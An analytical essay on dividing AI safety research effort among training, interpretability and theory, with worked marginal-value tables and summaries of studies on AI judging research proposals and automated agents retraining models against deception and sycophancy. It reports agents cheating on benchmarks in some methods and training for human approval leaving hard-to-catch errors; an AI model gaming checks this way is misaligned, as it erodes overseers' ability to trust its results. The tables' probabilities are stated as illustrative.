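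*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical AI safety. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The technical workforce grew by about 26% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 800 by the end of 2026.

These totals are rough. The author compiled them from a list of known organizations, and a reader then named some others that the author had never come across. Sorting the 600 people by approach adds uncertainty, because someone who trains a model to be honest and then examines its internal workings could count under two approaches.

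If the list misses the same share of the people working on each approach, every headcount is too low by the same factor, and under logarithmic returns the ranking of approaches stays the same. But if it mostly misses staff at AI companies, the approaches those companies prefer will look more neglected than they are.

### Where the next researcher should go

The next table divides 600 technical researchers among three approaches. The total comes from the estimate above, but the headcount for each approach and the target probabilities are invented for illustration. The example assumes that exactly one target is true.

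| Approach | Target | Target probability | Researchers | Value of the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fixing the failures that tests can measure is enough | 0.5 | 360 | 1.4 |
| Interpretability | Tests miss dangerous failures, but people can find them by examining a model's internal workings | 0.3 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Theory | Safety requires a much deeper understanding of how such systems learn and choose | 0.2 | 60 | 3.3 |

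The last column is the target probability divided by the headcount, multiplied by 1,000. Headcounts can stand in for total past effort if all three approaches have grown at the same rate.

The next researcher should work on theory, even though its target is the least likely of the three. They would add twice as much there as in interpretability and 2.4 times as much as in training. The next 60 people should all join theory, after which another researcher would add as much in interpretability as in theory. Of the 60 after that, 36 should go to interpretability and 24 to theory. The field would then have 720 people, split in proportion to how likely each target is, and all three approaches should grow in that proportion.

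At 26% annual growth, a field of 600 researchers gains about 156 people in a year, so newcomers could correct the imbalance in about nine months without anyone changing fields. The present imbalance also does fairly little harm, wasting about 5% of all effort, equivalent to the work of 28 people.

The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before theory stopped being the best choice.

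| Input | Assumed | Theory stops being best at |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability of theory | 20% | 11% |
| Researchers already on theory | 60 | 120 |
| Speed of progress on theory, compared with the others | Equal | Half |
| Share of interpretability's value that survives if its target is false | None | 43% |
| How fast marginal returns fall (b) | 1 (logarithmic) | 0.51 |
| The newcomer's productivity at interpretability, compared with theory | Equal | Double |

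These margins are small. Sensible people could disagree about whether theory's target has a 20% or a 10% chance of being true, and the value of b is no more certain. A young field may follow the square-root law (b = 0.5), in which case training is only about 2% ahead of theory.

Assigning one researcher to the wrong approach does much less harm than these margins suggest, because the choice is easy to get wrong only when the options are close in value. As with gene therapy, giving theory 20% of all effort when its target has a 10% chance of being the right one wastes less than 4% of the total effort.

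### Judging which direction is right

All of this depends on someone's judgement of the target probabilities. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing resources between research directions as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a new theory forced them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because overconfidence could lead someone to release a dangerous system before anybody notices it.

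*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement on a smaller scale by asking which of two AI safety research proposals is better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

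The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the researchers agreed 83% of the time. The models' results have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and almost all were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

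Even the 60% may be partly due to luck. If ten models guessed at random, the best would reach 60% about a third of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here, so general ability doesn't seem to guarantee success on this task.

A reader of the online post *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models had little room to reason and no web search. The objection seems fair, since a funder deciding on a large program would spend far longer. The scores therefore measure quick judgement, and both people and models might do better with more time.

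The human figure also needs care, because estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. Discussing the proposals and requiring strong confidence raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large score gap raised it to 77%. Some of the early disagreement came from one person misreading a proposal, which is easy to correct. A funder could copy this procedure cheaply by having reviewers argue in pairs and state their confidence before submitting final scores. But researchers who agree can all be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked.

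If these percentages did measure accuracy, a funder could use them to decide how much weight to give one opinion. Suppose a funder starts with the three-approach example and asks a judge whether theory or interpretability is more likely to be right. If the judge is right 77% of the time and prefers interpretability, the odds of interpretability against theory are multiplied by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3, which is enough to overturn theory's twofold lead. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the odds are multiplied by 1.5, and theory remains the better choice. Three such judges who all preferred interpretability would be enough if their errors were independent, but three copies of the same model would not be, because they would tend to make the same errors.

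AI systems seem better at deciding how to investigate a question than at choosing one. Hall and Myers (2026) compared AI proposals with a leading political scientist's published work in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a different weakness. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same scientific communities published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same tasks and methods as the communities but rarely the same concrete approaches. This test rewards a model for predicting what other people will do, which is not what a funder looking for a neglected approach wants. However, when experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to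 AI ideas that no human paper shared, which is evidence against treating an AI system's unusual suggestions as overlooked opportunities.

### When research labor becomes cheap

Because AI systems can do so much of the work, they can change the best way to divide research effort even if they can't choose the directions. The new organization Sequent is betting on scale and automation to increase confidence in alignment, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The best evidence so far that such automation can work comes from problems where success is easy to measure.

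In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). For each failure, five AI agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to retrain a small model, testing them on several benchmarks and sharing the results. Twenty-eight human researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same tests.

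The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. But the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to larger models.

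In another test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well. This is weak evidence that agents could divide effort between whole approaches without human guidance, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, and an agent could abandon any idea that scored badly.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. If an agent's hour achieved as much as a person's and nothing else cost money, the same budget would buy 37.5 times as much work. At the institute with saturating returns, the budget for ten researchers would buy the work of 375. The best share for antivirals would then fall from 85% to 36%, while the share for immune drugs would rise from 15% to 34% and the share for gene therapy from zero to 31%.

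With logarithmic returns, by contrast, making work on an approach 37.5 times cheaper adds about five doublings of effort, but spending 1% more still buys only 1% more effort. The best division of money therefore remains the proportional split once new work far exceeds old work. Cheap labor favors spreading money across more approaches only because earlier work no longer matters much, so a large program can start on approaches that a small one would not fund.

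Human researchers may still have to switch approaches if agents can work only on training. Suppose agents raise the total effort on training to ten times its present level. In the three-approach example, the value of adding one more person to training falls from 1.4 to 0.14, while it stays at 1.7 for interpretability and 3.3 for theory. People should then leave the work that agents can do, unless they contribute something the agents lack. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Better benchmarks could be especially valuable, because agents that optimized a single benchmark produced no improvement that carried over to other tests.

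Using many agents doesn't guarantee a wide range of ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. Chen and colleagues also found that diversity of ideas did not correlate with performance. On tests like these, concentrating effort on one approach makes sense because agents get a score quickly and can copy whatever works. For a problem with no such score, a funder who wants several approaches has to assign agents to each one.

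### When checking or computing power is scarce

More agents help much less when people have to check the results. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 at the rate given by Chen and colleagues, not counting the computing power used for training. Having a person spend an hour checking each of 150 methods, at $150 an hour, would cost $22,500, more than 23 times as much. The benchmarks removed most of this cost, but they exist only for failures that people already know how to measure.

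Where no benchmark exists, a funder should apply the equal-marginal-value rule to reviewers' hours. Suppose a theory group receives 1,000 arguments a year and can properly check only 100. Another 10,000 arguments written by agents would add little, but one more reviewer could add a great deal. Extra arguments can even do harm. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training AI to win human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also cheat deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and their agents made no special effort to avoid detection.

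Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to contain more shared errors than human research, because agents have the same training and data. Shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging many judgements. If n judgements are equally reliable and each pair has a correlation of ρ between its errors, averaging them is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judgements are only as informative as 4.8 independent ones, and adding more copies can never raise this above five. With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred are as informative as nearly 17. A funder checking an important result may therefore gain more from a second kind of reviewer than from a thousand more copies of the first.

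Computing power can limit progress in the same way. Suppose each attempt takes ten hours of labor, which costs $1,500 from a person or $40 from an agent. If each attempt also uses $20 of computing power, agents reduce its total cost from $1,520 to $60. If it uses $50,000 of computing power, they reduce the total by only about 3%. Agents would then greatly increase the number of attempts in research that needs little computing power, but hardly change it in research that needs a lot.

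Time can be scarce too. Each method in the study took about 30 minutes to train, so five agents could test around 150 in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI system works for days. If each test took three days, five agents running one test at a time would complete only 50 in a month, a rate 45 times slower. When tests are this slow, choosing the next experiment well matters more than having many agents ready to run it. Hall and Myers found that the newest models are good at designing political science studies, so AI systems may help choose experiments once people have decided which problem to study.
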